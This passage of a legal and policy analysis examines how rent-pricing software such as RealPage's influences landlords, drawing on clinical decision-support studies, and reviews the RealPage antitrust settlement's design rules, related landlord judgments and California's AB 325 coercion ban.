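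These interviews give reason for caution about testimony in pricing cases. A property manager may sincerely say that she uses her own judgment and still charge more than she would have without the recommendation. Her account can establish that she felt free to reject the recommended price, but it is poor evidence of how much the recommendation affected what she charged.

Defaults can also make treatment more equal. When one health system made 90 days the default length for prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering statins, the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7 to 91.7 percent. Hispanic patients had been 19.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get one, and the gap shrank to 6.9 points, according to *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*. Preventing favoritism is also a reason to restrict leasing agents' discounts, but the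 statin default narrowed the gap while still letting prescribers choose a different length.

### A written reason for an antibiotic

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which the drugs usually don't help. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested whether having to justify the prescription would stop them. They randomly assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three interventions, or to none, for 18 months. The first was a software prompt for a written justification, which would appear in the patient's record. The second was a software prompt suggesting treatments other than antibiotics. The third was a monthly email comparing the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

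Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. It fell significantly further among clinicians who had to write justifications or received the emails, but not among those who only saw suggestions. The researchers then switched everything off and watched for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

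| Intervention that had ended | Start of the follow-up year | End of the follow-up year |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification and control groups shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. Only clinicians who had received the emails still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the software stopped requiring a reason, while the comparison with peers may have changed how they saw themselves.

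The improvement disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from the effort of writing the note or from knowing that others could see it. If writing reasons had taught doctors that antibiotics don't help with bronchitis, most of the improvement should have lasted. A vendor that dropped a justification requirement might see overrides return in the same way, including some it had rightly discouraged.

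A smaller pilot was less encouraging. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate of inappropriate prescribing dropped from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year across all participants, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the three interventions. All the clinicians had completed a training module and knew they were in a study. The pilot may have been too small to separate the interventions' effects, especially when prescribing was falling so fast. A later review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools used alone.

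### Alerts that doctors click through

Requiring a reason works much less well for drug alerts. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 percent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Many alerts warn of problems that don't apply to the patient, and doctors who keep dismissing them can start to dismiss the important ones out of habit. This is usually called alert fatigue.

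Some alerts leave doctors no sensible option except to override them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds doctors to check what medicines a newly admitted patient takes at home. It also appeared by accident when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record.

Doctors who override most alerts may still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, and its reviewers judged about a third of them inappropriate. Most of the alerts behind the other two-thirds wasted the doctor's attention. But some of the inappropriate overrides allowed drug combinations that put patients at risk of seizures or dangerously low blood pressure, so a hospital can't safely switch off all the alerts.

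What doctors give as a reason often says little. At two Saudi hospitals, the alert offered a menu of eleven reasons and a text box. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* tallied about 4.2 million overridden alerts:

| Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
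| Typed text | Less than 0.5% |

The most common reason records only that a physician approved the override, not why. This reason and the blanks together account for 81 percent of the total. Of the 13,461 typed entries, 68 percent were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The American primary-care doctors, whose records were tidier, chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9 percent of overrides and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9 percent. For another 15.7 percent, they indicated that the patient had already tolerated the combination. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the same top three reasons, in the same order, in older data from another hospital. These are good reasons if true, but a click on "will monitor" doesn't establish that anyone later monitored the patient. The first two options also make it sound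 as though the doctor is following the alert's advice. In primary care, doctors chose "other" for 98 overrides and explained only 18 of them.

### Why some reasons are real and others are "CCCC"

Doctors in both the antibiotic trial and the Saudi hospitals were asked to explain their decisions. One difference is how often they were asked. During the follow-up year, the 248 clinicians in the antibiotic study saw 7,489 patients with infections that didn't call for antibiotics, or about 30 each. A clinician who prescribed antibiotics to 6 percent of them would have had to justify about two such prescriptions a year, few enough to write an honest reason each time. The property manager who doubts six of her thirty recommendations each morning would have to write about 1,500 reasons over 250 working days, which would take 100 hours at four minutes each.

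It also matters who reads the reason. The antibiotic note went into the patient's record, where a colleague treating the same patient might see it. A doctor who types "Gjgfh" into an alert box presumably expects that nobody will read it. In the earlier model of the burden of a rejection, the chance of a challenge is close to zero if nobody reads the required reason, and typing "CCCC" takes only a second or two. The requirement then discourages almost no rejections and collects almost no useful information.

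The last difference is whether a bad reason has any consequence. The Saudi software evidently let an order through with no reason at all. RealPage's pricing advisors read each manager's commentary and could reject it, so few managers were likely to type "CCCC". But under strict review, managers learn which reasons get accepted. If "construction nearby" always works, they will enter it even for floor plans with no construction nearby. Yardi's alleged "who, when and why" fields could produce either meaningless entries or reasons chosen to get approval, depending on whether its revenue managers ever used the fields in the weekly call.

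A pricing vendor could find out whether managers are giving real reasons by checking a sample against facts. If managers cite construction at forty buildings and the city has issued permits near only five of them, the reasons are mostly entered just to get past the prompt. Asking for fewer reasons would also help, because a manager who has to explain only her two largest disagreements each morning has time to explain them properly.

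### Which alerts doctors follow

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that stronger alerts stopped more prescriptions at one hospital. Reminders stopped about 1 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54 percent and mandatory alerts 97 percent. However, the hospital didn't assign the alert levels at random. Warnings mostly covered wrong doses or quantities, while reminders covered problems such as an unsuitable diagnosis, so doctors may also have taken warnings more seriously because of the problems they flagged.

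Doctors can also follow a milder alert if it is specific to the patient they are treating. Some patients carry gene variants that slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts about these patients, or 63 percent. The yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors were tiring of the alerts.

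Almost all the disagreement concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. Doctors accepted only 40 percent of the alerts for these patients, compared with 96 percent for everyone else. A doctor may reason that a patient who has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble can go on taking it despite the genetic test result. This may sometimes be wrong, since harm from these drugs can build up slowly. The 63 percent average hides the difference between the two groups, and the hospital would learn more by rewriting the alert for existing users than by making it harder to dismiss. A pricing vendor could split its acceptance rate in the same way, for instance between new leases and renewals, where the manager already knows the tenant.

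### The alert that worked and had to be stopped

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors kept doing it. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a stricter method that Brian Strom and colleagues tested in 2006. They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to either the usual phone calls or a near hard stop, an alert that blocked the order for the second drug.

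The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor with an urgent case could call the pharmacy or get past the alert on screen by entering one specific reason, that the antibiotic was to prevent a type of pneumonia. Doctors used that on-screen exception for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts. In the control group, the software logged when an alert would have appeared but didn't show it, and doctors didn't reorder the drug in 13.5 percent of those cases. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

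Four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed or missed. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. A third waited three days for the antibiotic, and the fourth, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment, even though the alert had an exception for one preventive use. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that they could trace to these lapses, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had wondered whether denying the alert to the control group would be ethical.

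The board may have been too cautious. Nobody had counted how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say that without this figure the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. But the alert had appeared for only 52 patients, so four lapses was not a small number. The lapses also would not have shown up in the main result, because it counted a doctor who gave up on a drug her patient needed as a success. An acceptance rate does the same when a manager gives up on a justified discount.

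The case resembles Yardi's alleged locks, under which a leasing agent had to find a director before changing a rent. A designer can foresee some exceptions and build them into the screen, but someone still has to be available to handle the rest. A landlord with such a lock could record the changes that agents asked for and didn't get, then check how long those apartments stayed empty.

### Where rents differ from prescriptions

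Hospitals can often use evidence from outside the software to tell which choice is better. Trials and long experience support the view that antibiotics don't help with most bronchitis, so prescribing them less often for it is an improvement. There is no comparable evidence that $1,836 is the right rent for unit 4C, because the number comes from one model's forecast. A fall in overrides could mean that managers are making fewer mistakes or that more of the software's mistakes are going uncorrected.

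The two kinds of software also serve different interests. A default for generic drugs saves money for the health system and usually for the patient, and the doctor is supposed to act for the patient. The property manager works for the landlord, so a feature that helps her follow the landlord's goals more closely may cost the renter more. The hospital also chose its own default and had no product to sell to its doctors, whereas RealPage wrote both the recommendation and the rules for rejecting it.

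Unlike a default of ten tablets, a recommended rent changes over time, so small errors can accumulate in a way that the prescribing trials couldn't measure. But most pricing mistakes are easier to put right. If a locked price keeps 4C empty for three extra days, the landlord loses about $180, whereas three days without warfarin can cause a stroke. Landlords can therefore use cruder locks than hospitals can, at least where the only loss is their own.

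## The software changes required by the RealPage settlement

RealPage agreed to change its pricing software in a settlement with the federal government. The Department of Justice proposed the terms on November 24, 2025, in a consent judgment, a court order that both sides accept without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. Most of the terms restrict the use of competitors' data, but two sections also cover the approval screen, auto-accept and the pricing advisors. They apply to every RealPage product that recommends or sets apartment rents, including Lease Rent Options (LRO).

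| What RealPage must do | Alleged feature it answers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Make clients set their own auto-accept limits | Default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | 180 days |
| Limit daily increases and decreases in the recommendation equally | A "governor" that held back decreases | 180 days |
| Let recommendations fall below the market range as far as they can exceed it | A fixed floor with a flexible ceiling | 180 days |
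| Stop lowering the target number of leases, except to round it | "Revenue protection" mode | 180 days |
| Use only the building's own information when raising the price of a full floor plan | A "sold-out" rule that used competitors' data | 180 days |
| Remove whatever prohibits, discourages or impedes a rejection | One-at-a-time rejections with written reasons | 180 days |
| Stop rewarding clients or staff for acceptance | Pressure on clients to accept | Immediate |
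| Keep advisors from passing on other landlords' private data | Advisors who served competing landlords | 60 days |

The deadlines run from the court's entry of an interim order. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), its public explanation of the settlement, that order bound RealPage to the terms while the judge considered them. If the judge signed the order on the day the parties filed it, the 180 days ended on May 23, 2026.

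### Auto-accept with the landlord's own limits

RealPage can offer auto-accept only if the client sets the limits individually, including the largest increase or decrease. In its summary, the Justice Department says landlords must set the limits themselves, but in its detailed explanation it says they must only have the option to. The old software would have met this weaker requirement because clients could already change the defaults. The judgment's wording supports the stricter reading.

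Even under that version, RealPage might enter 3 percent in the box and ask the client to confirm it. It is unclear whether clicking "confirm" counts as setting a limit. The opioid trials suggest that a prefilled number would influence the limits clients choose, even though they could change it. An empty box that clients fill in themselves would fit the judgment better.

Landlords may still choose wide limits, such as changes of up to 20 percent a day, and advisors may recommend them. Landlords can also still turn on auto-accept at 0 percent, as advisors used to suggest, because entering zero counts as setting a limit.

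The limits on auto-accept don't have to be symmetrical either. Suppose 4C's landlord allows automatic increases of up to 5 percent but no automatic decreases. On Monday the software recommends raising the rent from $1,800 to $1,854, and the increase takes effect. On Tuesday it recommends going back to $1,800, but the manager is busy and the rent stays at $1,854. This arrangement appears to satisfy the judgment because the landlord chose it, even though rent cuts, unlike increases, have to wait until someone has time to approve them.

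Partial auto-accept is harder to classify. The judgment defines auto-accept as a feature that implements the recommended price if it falls within the limits, whereas partial auto-accept acts on recommendations outside them. A judge would probably treat it as part of the same feature, but a literal reading of the definition could exclude it.

The judgment also treats a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive information, so an advisor can't tell one landlord what auto-accept limits a rival uses. Greystar's director once sent this kind of information to Willow Bridge.

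### Equal limits on increases and decreases

RealPage may keep a governor, the rule that limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, but the limit must be the same in both directions and the client must choose it. With a 5 percent limit, the recommendation for 4C's floor plan could move in one day from $1,800 to anywhere between $1,710 and $1,890.

Equal limits don't produce equal numbers of increases and decreases, and their effect on renters depends on the market. If demand drops and the best rent falls by 10 percent, the software will take 11 days to recommend the full cut to a landlord that has chosen a 1 percent limit. The same limit would slow increases in a rising market, but a landlord could tighten it when rents start to fall and loosen it when they recover.

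The alleged governor could also replace a decrease with the recent average rent. In practice this blocked the decrease, so it probably violates the symmetry rule. But the judgment defines a governor as a limit "by a certain percentage", and RealPage could argue that substituting an average doesn't fit that definition.

The Department said the range of rents at comparable buildings had a "soft ceiling" and a "hard floor", because recommendations could allegedly go above it but not below it. Suppose the range for 4C's floor plan runs from $1,700 to $1,900. If the software may recommend $1,995, 5 percent above the top, it must also be able to recommend $1,615, 5 percent below the bottom.

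The default is again uncertain. RealPage must let clients "set parameters that permit" recommendations below the floor, which could mean that the floor stays in place unless the client changes the setting. The Justice Department reads the term more strictly, as requiring RealPage to allow equal movement past both ends of the range, with the landlord choosing the maximum. If RealPage follows the weaker reading, many landlords may keep the hard floor because they never change their settings.

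The settlement bans the software from lowering lease targets, so it can no longer set a target of seven new leases when ten apartments are vacant. The landlord presumably still can, since the target is supposed to reflect how many apartments the landlord wants to lease.

### What counts as impeding a rejection

The broadest design rule bans anything that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a price. Requiring users to write a long explanation for each rejection would almost certainly break this rule, as would the LRO feature that, according to Maryland's attorney general, undid some landlords' overrides at the next weekly calculation.

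However, the judgment lets landlords use RealPage's software to record why they rejected a price. If 4C's landlord wants a written reason for every override, the property manager may still have to fill out the same four-minute form. RealPage would have a weaker claim to this exception if it turned the form on by default for every client, because the exception protects records that landlords choose to keep.

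A landlord's own restrictions raise a similar problem. Suppose RealPage offers a setting that lets landlords prevent leasing agents from changing rents. Read literally, the judgment might forbid this setting because it stops some users from overriding a price. But the landlord chooses the restriction, and the judgment is meant to protect the landlord's independence from RealPage. A court would probably allow the setting if the landlord could change it without RealPage's help.

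Every override takes some effort, since typing $1,810 takes longer than clicking "accept". The outside monitor that the judgment provides for would therefore need a baseline for how much effort is reasonable. Under one possible baseline, keeping yesterday's price would take one click, the same as accepting the new one, and entering a different price would take no longer than typing it.

In the earlier example, the manager who doubted six of her thirty recommendations needed 24 minutes to reject them on the old screen. If RealPage removed the form but still made her reject prices one at a time, at ten seconds each, she would need one minute. That short delay would probably change few of her decisions. But a manager who distrusted all thirty prices would need five minutes to reject them and only one click to accept them. A button for keeping all of yesterday's prices would remove that difference.

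RealPage's logs could provide better evidence than timing users with a stopwatch. Friction discourages small overrides first, so a monitor could count overrides of less than $20 before and after the change. If these rose sharply while large overrides hardly changed, the old form had probably been discouraging the small ones. The monitor would need the original prices, because RealPage's 1 percent test counts many small overrides as acceptances.

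This comparison is weakened by the fact that RealPage had to stop using competitors' private data by the same deadline, so managers might override more often because the recommendations had changed. Comparing landlords that kept the form with landlords that dropped it would help, though those that kept it may have been stricter with their managers all along.

The code won't show whether RealPage's advisors call clients about rejected recommendations, but the monitor can interview the company's employees and inspect its records. RealPage also may not retaliate against clients who volunteer information, so a property manager could report that an advisor still calls her boss whenever she cuts a rent. The judgment doesn't mention such calls, but it defines the product to include services that generate price recommendations. If the advisory service qualifies, routinely reporting rejected recommendations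 to a property manager's boss would be hard to defend.

RealPage also accepted terms that make a vague rule easier to enforce. The government needs to prove only that a violation is more likely than not. A court can hold RealPage in contempt for violating a provision that isn't "clear and unambiguous on its face", as long as the provision is specific and reasonably detailed when read in light of its purpose. RealPage could still argue that "impedes in any way" isn't specific enough for a designer to know how many clicks are too many.

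### Advisors and rewards

The settlement bars RealPage from requiring clients to accept recommended prices or offering them incentives to do so. A revenue guarantee that paid out only to landlords who followed 80 percent of recommendations would presumably violate this term. RealPage also can't reward its staff for getting clients to accept recommended prices.

The ban applies to rewarding advisors when managers accept prices, so an advisor can still urge a manager to accept $1,836 without such a reward. RealPage could also give advisors bonuses when clients renew their contracts or report that they are satisfied. An advisor who thinks clients are more likely to renew if they accept more prices would still have much the same reason to push for acceptance.

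Advisors may still discuss prices and software settings with individual clients, using public data or the client's own. They may not share another landlord's private data, and they must swear once a year that they haven't. The judgment doesn't stop one advisor from working for competing landlords in the same neighborhood. An advisor who learns from one client that leasing has slowed can't easily forget it when advising the landlord across the street.

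The settlement sets tighter rules for RealPage's client meetings. RealPage can explain how its software works but can't discuss pricing strategies or trends drawn from private data. A compliance officer must attend each meeting or send someone trained in antitrust law, and must report prohibited discussions to the government. In 2021, a RealPage employee told clients that acceptance had grown. A similar statement now might count as an explanation of the software or as a discussion of pricing strategy.

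### Can a rejected recommendation still raise rents?

Federal law requires a public comment period before a judge approves a settlement like this one. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger competition, objected in February that recommendations can raise rents even when landlords reject them.

In its example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every client in a market. Each landlord knows that its competitors have probably received similar advice, so it feels safe raising rents by 10 percent. For 4C's floor plan, the recommendation would be $2,160 and the new rent $1,980, an increase of $180 a month. No landlord accepted the recommendation, even by the Department's loosest measure of 5 percent, but every renter pays more. RealPage wouldn't need private data or override friction to produce this result.

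The example depends on landlords trusting one another to raise rents too. A landlord that stayed at $1,800 while its neighbors charged $1,980 could fill its building quickly, and the neighbors might then have to cut their rents. The two laboratory markets described earlier give mixed evidence on whether software keeps sellers from undercutting one another. A default algorithm raised prices in one, but sellers with an algorithmic advisor ended up charging less in the other.

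The American Antitrust Institute is right that a low acceptance rate doesn't prove a recommendation had little effect. It suggests measuring the gap between the recommended and final price instead, but that measure can also fail. In the Institute's own example, the gap is $180. If RealPage had recommended $1,980 and every landlord had accepted, the gap would be zero, but renters would pay the same rent.

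Landlords can still type information about competitors into the software, and RealPage can use it when recommending their rents. The institute also objects to this, and believes that RealPage can train its models on the information, but the judgment forbids that. The institute warned that the definition of "unaffiliated property" was ambiguous enough for RealPage to claim that it could keep using all its clients' data, although the institute thought the stricter reading was probably correct.

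The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (May 2026) answered eight submissions about the settlement. The Department maintained that the terms were an effective and appropriate remedy, according to *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the legal-training company Learn Laws. The Department had argued in November that the design rules would lead landlords to make more independent decisions, because they would set their own limits and have no outside incentive to accept the software's recommendations. That argument addresses pressure on each landlord, but not the possibility that all of them independently move towards the same inflated price.

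If rents stay high, the government can return to court to seek stronger terms during the five years after the judgment takes effect. It must show a reasonable probability that the existing terms didn't fully fix the problem. The institute asked the Department to track rents in the affected markets for this purpose.

### What landlords agreed to

The Justice Department has also proposed judgments for several landlords in the case. Its filing list, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, shows proposals for Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August 2025 and LivCor in December 2025. Willow Bridge followed in July 2026. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* for Pinnacle accompanies another proposed judgment, filed in September.

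Willow Bridge's terms contain no rule on auto-accept, even though its own director had asked Greystar about that feature. The Department of Justice did include some rules on how other companies' pricing software may work if Willow Bridge uses it:

| Feature | RealPage's judgment | Willow Bridge's proposed judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Client must set the limits | No specific rule |
| Price floor or limit on decreases | Must allow equal movement up and down | Allowed if Willow Bridge or the building's owner selects it without using other owners' private data |
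| Required acceptance | Banned | Banned |
| Rewards for acceptance | Any incentive banned | Financial rewards banned |
| Difficult rejections | Banned | No specific rule |

Willow Bridge could therefore use another vendor's software with default auto-accept limits and a required reason for every override, if the software met the other terms. It would have to notify the government 30 days beforehand and get the vendor to certify that the software complied. When Willow Bridge uses its own pricing program, RaMi, for buildings it manages, the program is subject to limits on data but no rules about its approval screen.

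LivCor's proposed judgment would bar it from using software that relies on competitively sensitive data and from sharing such data with other landlords, according to the Justice Department. The official summary doesn't mention auto-accept or overrides.

### Where the cases stand

Law360 reported in May 2026 that the judge had approved RealPage's settlement. The Justice Department explained that in such cases a court asks only whether a settlement is "within the reaches of the public interest", so approval doesn't mean that the judge considered these the best possible rules.

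The exact date of entry is uncertain because the terms the Department of Justice proposed for Willow Bridge that July still referred to what would happen "after entry" of RealPage's judgment. This wording may be left over from an earlier draft. The interim order had already bound RealPage, but the date of entry determines when the judgment expires. The judgment lasts seven years, and the government can end it after four.

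By early December 2026, neither the government nor RealPage appeared to have announced a monitor's name or a list of changes to the approval screen. Even a monitor appointed in June might not have to submit a first report until January 2027, because the deadline falls six months after the government approves a work plan. The public may never read that report, since the judgment generally keeps the monitor's findings confidential. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. RealPage's compliance officer must also audit the product features twice a year, though those audits don't have to cover the ban on rewards.

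The renters' class action is further along, and a judge gave final approval to its settlements in October, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people who paid rent at properties licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Renters qualify whether or not their landlord accepted the recommended price.

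Several states are still suing. In the North Carolina case, RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. LivCor has settled with nine states in the same case for $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

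A federal judge in Tennessee ruled that Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. These governments can't seek compensation for residents because the class settlements already cover those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Kentucky has since settled with Greystar, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*. The same court later refused to let states join settlement talks but agreed to consider their objections to any deal, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

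The District of Columbia has a separate case in its own court. It settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. A judge has canceled the March 29, 2027 jury trial date for its claims against RealPage and other landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. If a state wins a court order against RealPage, the order could include stricter design rules than the federal judgment, which leaves states free to pursue their own claims and pass their own laws.

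## Laws against coercing sellers to adopt recommended prices

California's Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), in force since January 1, 2026, makes it illegal to coerce another seller into adopting a recommended price. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, and applies to anyone who sells or uses shared pricing software in the state, whatever the product. Its rule is narrower than the one in RealPage's settlement, which binds only RealPage but bars it from impeding the rejection of a recommended price in any way.

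### What California's law covers

AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits using or distributing one if the person doing so "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price" that the algorithm produced.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a pricing method as common if two or more persons use it and it uses competitor data to influence a price. The method doesn't have to be software, so a shared spreadsheet could qualify. The coercion ban also covers recommended "commercial terms" such as availability and output. A vendor that forced a landlord to keep apartments empty might therefore break the law even if the landlord set every rent freely.

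The law applies even when the competitor data is public, because the final version makes no exception for such data, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban software that relies on nonpublic competitor data, as another firm, Morgan Lewis (2025), noted.

Yardi won the Mach case, but the coercion ban could still apply if it now required California landlords to restrict overrides in the way the Mach renters alleged. The rents that Yardi's agents collected by phone are competitor data in the ordinary sense, so Revenue IQ would probably count as a common pricing algorithm unless a client had set it to use only the client's own data.

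A pricing program that one company builds and uses alone doesn't count as a common pricing algorithm. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a legislative analysis saying that businesses with "their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected."

### What "coerce" might mean

AB 325 defines "distribute", "price" and "person", but not "coerce". The best official indication of what "coerce" means is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), an analysis written for a July 2025 hearing. In it, committee staff write that coercion arises when someone imposes negative consequences on a seller for not accepting the desired price, such as charging a financial penalty, withholding a financial benefit, hiding the seller's listings, or adjusting the algorithm to work against the seller. The analysis covers a June draft of the bill, and a court might give its examples limited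 weight.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition in that draft would cover separately designed programs that happened to learn from similar data, and that the coercion clause wasn't tied to a common pricing algorithm. Legislators fixed both problems in the final text. They did not act on a third objection, that coercion "is not an antitrust concept" and that nobody had accused a developer of it.

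That objection was weak. California has had a model jury instruction on coercion in antitrust cases since 2003, and the Mach renters had already made a similar accusation against Yardi in a California court, though as part of a conspiracy claim and not as a separate offense.

The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3408. Vertical Restraints* (2023) describes coercion as conduct that interferes with a reseller's freedom to sell according to its own judgment. Jurors may consider whether the supplier penalized the reseller for ignoring its suggestions, made an important benefit depend on following them, or required approval to depart from them. They may also consider each side's bargaining power. A supplier's own decision to stop dealing with a reseller doesn't count as coercion.

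Judges developed these distinctions in disputes over manufacturers that told shops what to charge. In *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), the drug company Parke, Davis had published suggested minimum prices, and some drugstores in Washington and Richmond sold its vitamins for less. The company told wholesalers it would cut them off if they supplied the discounters. It also persuaded stores to stop advertising discounts by assuring each one that its rivals would stop too. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may announce a price and refuse to sell to shops that ignore it, but that Parke, Davis had gone further and organized an illegal combination.

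*Simpson v. Union Oil* (1964) concerned a gas station that Richard Simpson leased from Union Oil for a year at a time. The company supplied the gasoline and set the retail price at 29.9 cents a gallon. Simpson charged 27.9 cents during a local price war, and Union Oil refused to renew his lease. The Court held that the company could not use its leases and supply agreements to coerce dealers into charging its prices, even though Simpson had signed those agreements.

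Since 2007, federal courts have judged minimum-price agreements case by case, by their effects, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. The two older rulings still help distinguish a suggestion from coercion. They fit pricing software imperfectly because a landlord that defies a vendor would lose only a program, a smaller loss than the gas station Simpson stood to lose. The landlord's loss would be more serious if one vendor dominated the market and there were few alternatives.

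Under the older rule, a vendor that drops every client whose acceptance rate falls below 80 percent, without discussion, is refusing to deal, which the jury instruction permits. Oddly, if the vendor first warns clients and asks them to promise to accept more recommendations, it is behaving more like Parke, Davis, even though most clients would prefer the warning.

### Is the coercion ban new?

Lawyers disagree about whether the coercion ban adds anything to existing law. Pillsbury treats it as a new offense. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the bill as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard." Two articles on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, also disagree. According to one, the law may not reach beyond existing violations, because it requires either a conspiracy or coercion. According to the other, the coercion ban is new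 and its importance depends on how courts read it.

The argument that California's law added nothing new rests on *Kolling v. Dow Jones* (1982), which the Judicial Council quotes in its notes to the jury instruction. A conspiracy normally needs two willing participants, but under *Kolling*, a supplier that coerces a dealer into following its prices has formed an unlawful combination with that dealer. A California court could already have applied that idea to a software vendor.

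But read literally, the new clause requires proof only that a seller was coerced into adopting a price set by a common pricing algorithm, not that there was a combination or any harm to competition. Pillsbury's reading fits the text better, though a judge who thinks the result too harsh could interpret "coerces" narrowly.

### Five designs under the California text

No court appears to have ruled on the coercion ban by early December 2026, so the conclusions below are predictions. They assume that the vendor imposes the design and that its software uses competitor data and has several clients. Coercion requires a threat or a penalty under the narrow reading of the ban, while the test under the broad reading, taken from the jury instruction, is whether the vendor interfered with the seller's own judgment.

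| Design | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept on by default | Safe | Probably safe |
| Bulk acceptance, but rejection one price at a time | Safe | Probably safe |
| Required reason for each rejection | Safe if any reason will do | Doubtful if the vendor judges the reason |
| Escalation to the manager's superior | Probably safe | Doubtful |
| Contract that makes adherence a condition | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |

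A landlord that can switch off auto-accept without losing anything is still free to set its own prices. The default may strongly affect rents, but it does so through inattention and convenience rather than threats. The vendor's sales methods could change this conclusion. But even if an advisor presented auto-accept as a command, as one RealPage presentation allegedly did, a landlord would still have to show what it expected to happen if it disobeyed.

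Bulk acceptance looks safe for similar reasons, at least when a rejection takes ten seconds. If each rejection requires a four-minute form, a manager who distrusts all thirty recommendations could need two hours every morning to reject them. The committee's phrase "negative consequences" might be broad enough to cover that paperwork, but its examples all involve vendors affecting the seller's money, visibility or treatment by the algorithm. A court would probably require more than a slow rejection process to find coercion.

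Requiring a manager to give a reason for an override is harder to judge because the requirement can take two forms. In one, she can type anything and the new rent takes effect, so she loses only four minutes. In the other, a pricing advisor must approve the reason first, so she needs the vendor's permission to depart from its suggestion, which is one of the factors in the jury instruction. RealPage's alleged process was closer to the second. Its lawyers could reply that the landlord hired the advisor for this purpose and could overrule him.

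Escalation raises the question of who counts as "another person." The property manager may feel coerced when the advisor phones her boss, the regional manager, about a rent cut. But the landlord is the seller, and if the regional manager listens to both of them and decides freely, the landlord has used its own judgment. The vendor's position would be weaker if the advisor said that the landlord could lose its discount or its access to support if it cut rents further, because the call would then threaten the company as well as embarrass its employee.

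The clearest case is a contract that lets the vendor fine or terminate a landlord for rejecting too many prices, because it makes an important service depend on compliance. The vendor would argue that the landlord accepted the terms voluntarily and could have bought other software. *Simpson* is a partial answer, since the dealer in that case had also signed. Such a contract would also be evidence of an agreement under the law's conspiracy ban, and the reasoning in *Gibson v. Cendyn* would not cover it, because no contract in that case bound the hotels to the recommended prices.

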